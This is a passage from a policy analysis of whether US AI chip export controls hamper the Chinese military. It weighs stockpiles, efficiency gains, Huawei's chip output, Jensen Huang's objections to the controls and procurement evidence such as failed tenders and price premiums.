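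But some PLA units have behaved like ordinary customers in a shortage. After the controls, some of their tenders failed, and they lowered their requirements and bought through shell companies. They would have had little reason to do this if they could have claimed the chips they wanted. They may have had priority for Huawei's chips but preferred Nvidia's, perhaps because their software already ran on them. Or perhaps only a few important programmes have priority, and the hundreds of small projects in the public notices do not.

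Giving the PLA priority for chips also cannot protect it from a slowdown among the civilian developers whose models it downloads. Beijing could lessen the slowdown by concentrating chips in one company, but it would then lose some of the competition that has produced several good models. Priority is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the limits can deprive the PLA of chips, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they slow progress in the models it uses.

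### Weapons due by 2027

Some analysts think the limits came too late to affect the weapons the PLA would need soonest. American intelligence agencies believe Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, said an earlier round of controls would not stop technologies on track for that date. She thought the controls were probably aimed mainly at capabilities for 2035.

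This is convincing for ships and missiles. A frigate that will be in service in 2027 already has its radar, wiring and most of its processors, and many of these rely on old kinds of chips that China can make. The navy can still add software. In March 2026, according to Military Times, an official military website described an AI algorithm that helps the frigate *Qinzhou* cover blind spots in air defence. The report does not specify what hardware the algorithm needs, but that hardware has to fit on the ship.

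The argument is weaker for software in headquarters, because the PLA can install a new language model within months of its release. It could be using a model that a Chinese company releases in early 2027 by the end of that year, but not if the chip shortage delays the release until 2028. Kavanagh thought the controls were aimed at AI that processes large amounts of information quickly or adapts to changing situations. Much of that is software, so the limits could have some effect by 2027, though probably a small one.

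Stockpiles could also delay the effect of the limits. In October 2023 Andrei Chang of the magazine *Kanwa Asian Defence* told the South China Morning Post that new American rules would not affect the modernization of the PLA's equipment for two or three years, because China had stored so many chips and chipmaking tools. He expected the PLA to be affected in the long run, since military chips need frequent replacement and China's factories depended on foreign tools. Those two or three years have passed, and public sources don't show whether the stocks have run down.

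If 2035 is the real target, Washington would have to keep the limits effective for nearly another decade. Rhodium Group's projections suggest this will be difficult, because fast growth in Chinese chip production would shrink the American lead by 2030 even under strict enforcement.

### Can efficiency and factory data replace chips?

Chatham House argues that American policy treats chips as a permanent chokepoint, although developers can now also improve AI by getting more from each chip through better algorithms, model designs and methods of running models. It accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model. It credits that release to better memory management and artificially generated training data rather than the most advanced chips.

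DeepSeek's V3 is a less clear example of efficiency making up for limited compute than it may seem, because the H800s that trained it did arithmetic about as fast as H100s. Its success reflects both efficient engineering and a gap in the first controls. Efficiency still matters for the PLA because many of its tasks need only a fixed level of performance, which more efficient methods can reach with less compute.

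But a more efficient method can also increase demand for chips. If an agent needs only a tenth of the computing power, a headquarters may give one to every officer instead of only to the commander's staff, and use as many chips as before. The limits would then affect how widely it used agents, but it would still have them.

USCC's paper *Two Loops* describes another way around the shortage. In the "digital loop," developers publish models, users improve them, and the improvements lead to better models. In the "physical loop," factories, warehouses and robots use the models and produce real-world data, which developers use to improve the next models. The controls mainly affect the digital loop, by restricting training chips. China can collect industrial data from its enormous manufacturing industry even if it can't buy Nvidia's best chips.

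Chinese companies have done well with less compute. By the paper's figures, Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Max model in 2025 with about a thirtieth of the operations that xAI, an American company, used for Grok 4. In the paper's assessment, the best American closed models were still slightly ahead of Chinese open ones, but by much less than the difference in compute might suggest.

The physical loop is less useful to the PLA than to Chinese industry. Data from warehouse robots could improve military logistics, and data from driverless vehicles could help unmanned ones. But factories don't produce the kind of data that military researchers lack, such as recordings of American submarines or radar images of hidden missile launchers. Developers also need chips to train models on industrial data, though a model for one type of robot may need far fewer than a leading language model.

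An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the military that deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems. That would make a lag of a few months in model quality less important for the PLA, but data and integration are among its weak points.

### Do the limits speed up Chinese chipmaking?

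Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls help the companies they are meant to hold back. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a senator at a December 2026 hearing read back Huang's remark to investors on a May 2025 earnings call that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". In his written statement for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

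The reasoning is that companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which then has more money for research and more programmers learning to use its software. After some years, the PLA could have a supply of good domestic chips that Washington cannot restrict. Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, made a similar prediction to the South China Morning Post in 2023 and expected China's military modernization to benefit.

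FDD replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan the next year, while the American controls began to take shape only after 2019. This history shows that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but the controls could still have made it try harder or led private companies to join in.

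Bresnick gives a better reply in a 2026 article, which argues that Beijing would keep subsidising its own chip industry even if the controls were relaxed, because it knows that Washington could cut off its chips at any time. China's response to the H200 licences supports this. Beijing held back many of the chips that Washington had allowed to be sold, which suggests that it is not content to depend on Nvidia.

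Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and China wants far more than its own factories can produce. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes with or without American competition, then letting in 100,000 H200s gives China 100,000 more chips and takes no sales from Huawei. Huang's argument still has some merit, because competition would push down Huawei's prices and give Chinese programmers a reason to stay with Nvidia's software. But those benefits would take years to appear, while the extra computing power would be available immediately.

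Controls on finished chips create demand for Huawei's chips, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. Critics of the chip controls could therefore consistently support the controls on machines. The argument that restrictions push China toward self-reliance is a much weaker reason to lift all of them than to sell China some chips.

Nvidia's position on the PLA is also hard to reconcile with Huang's broader argument. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, when questioned at the hearing about export licence applications, defended the company's view that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Both views can be right if Chinese companies would depend on Nvidia and the PLA would not. In that case, selling more chips would give Washington little direct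 influence over the PLA.

### What would have happened without the limits?

Researchers can't directly measure the effect of the limits, because there is no identical PLA that can buy any chip to compare with the real one. The PLA before October 2022 is a poor substitute, because ChatGPT appeared the following month and increased demand for AI chips everywhere. Since then the PLA has also reorganised its cyber, space and information forces and lost many of its senior officers, and Beijing has added its own limits. If a PLA project ran late in 2025, any of these changes could have been the cause.

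The American military isn't a good substitute either, but its chief AI officer called compute a bottleneck even though the Pentagon can legally buy Nvidia's best chips. A PLA officer who complained of a chip shortage might therefore be describing a problem that would exist without export controls.

A more practical test would compare PLA tenders for restricted chips with tenders for equipment that the controls do not cover, such as ordinary servers. Suppose 10 per cent of each failed before the controls, and afterwards the failure rate rose to 30 per cent for restricted chips but stayed the same for ordinary servers. The controls would then be the most likely cause of the difference. The table shows what researchers could compare and what they have found so far.

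| Measure | What would point to an effect | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Military buyers pay more for a restricted chip than ordinary buyers abroad | One blacklisted university paid about $61,500 for each H200 |
| Substitutions | Units accept slower or Chinese chips, or rent instead of buying | Several cases, but not what they did to the work |
| Failed tenders | Failures rise for restricted chips and not for ordinary servers | Some failures at one PLA institute, but no overall rate |
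| Delivery times | Restricted chips take longer to arrive | None |

If an H200 normally costs $30,000 to $40,000, the university paid roughly 50 to 100 per cent extra, though the contract may have included other equipment. At an extra $30,000 per chip, 16 chips would cost a PLA laboratory $480,000 more. That is negligible for a national programme, but it is almost three times the average value of a private firm's AI contract with the PLA. Higher prices might therefore stop some small experiments without affecting any major system.

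The best evidence on the PLA itself comes from WireScreen's procurement records. Costello concluded from them that the controls "introduced friction and shortages" but did not stop the military's access to advanced American chips. The failed tenders, hidden buyers and greater use of rented computing all support the claim of friction. The evidence for shortages is weaker, since a tender may have failed because no bidder had the chips or only because too few companies bid.

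Costello's estimate that the military took about a year to adapt is the closest thing to a measured delay. It describes how long buyers needed to find new suppliers and rewrite their requirements, so a weapon or command system will not necessarily enter service a year late. A unit that already had enough A100s may have lost no time, while one waiting for its first cluster could have lost most of the year. The second unit might lose more time whenever its suppliers could not get a new generation of chips.
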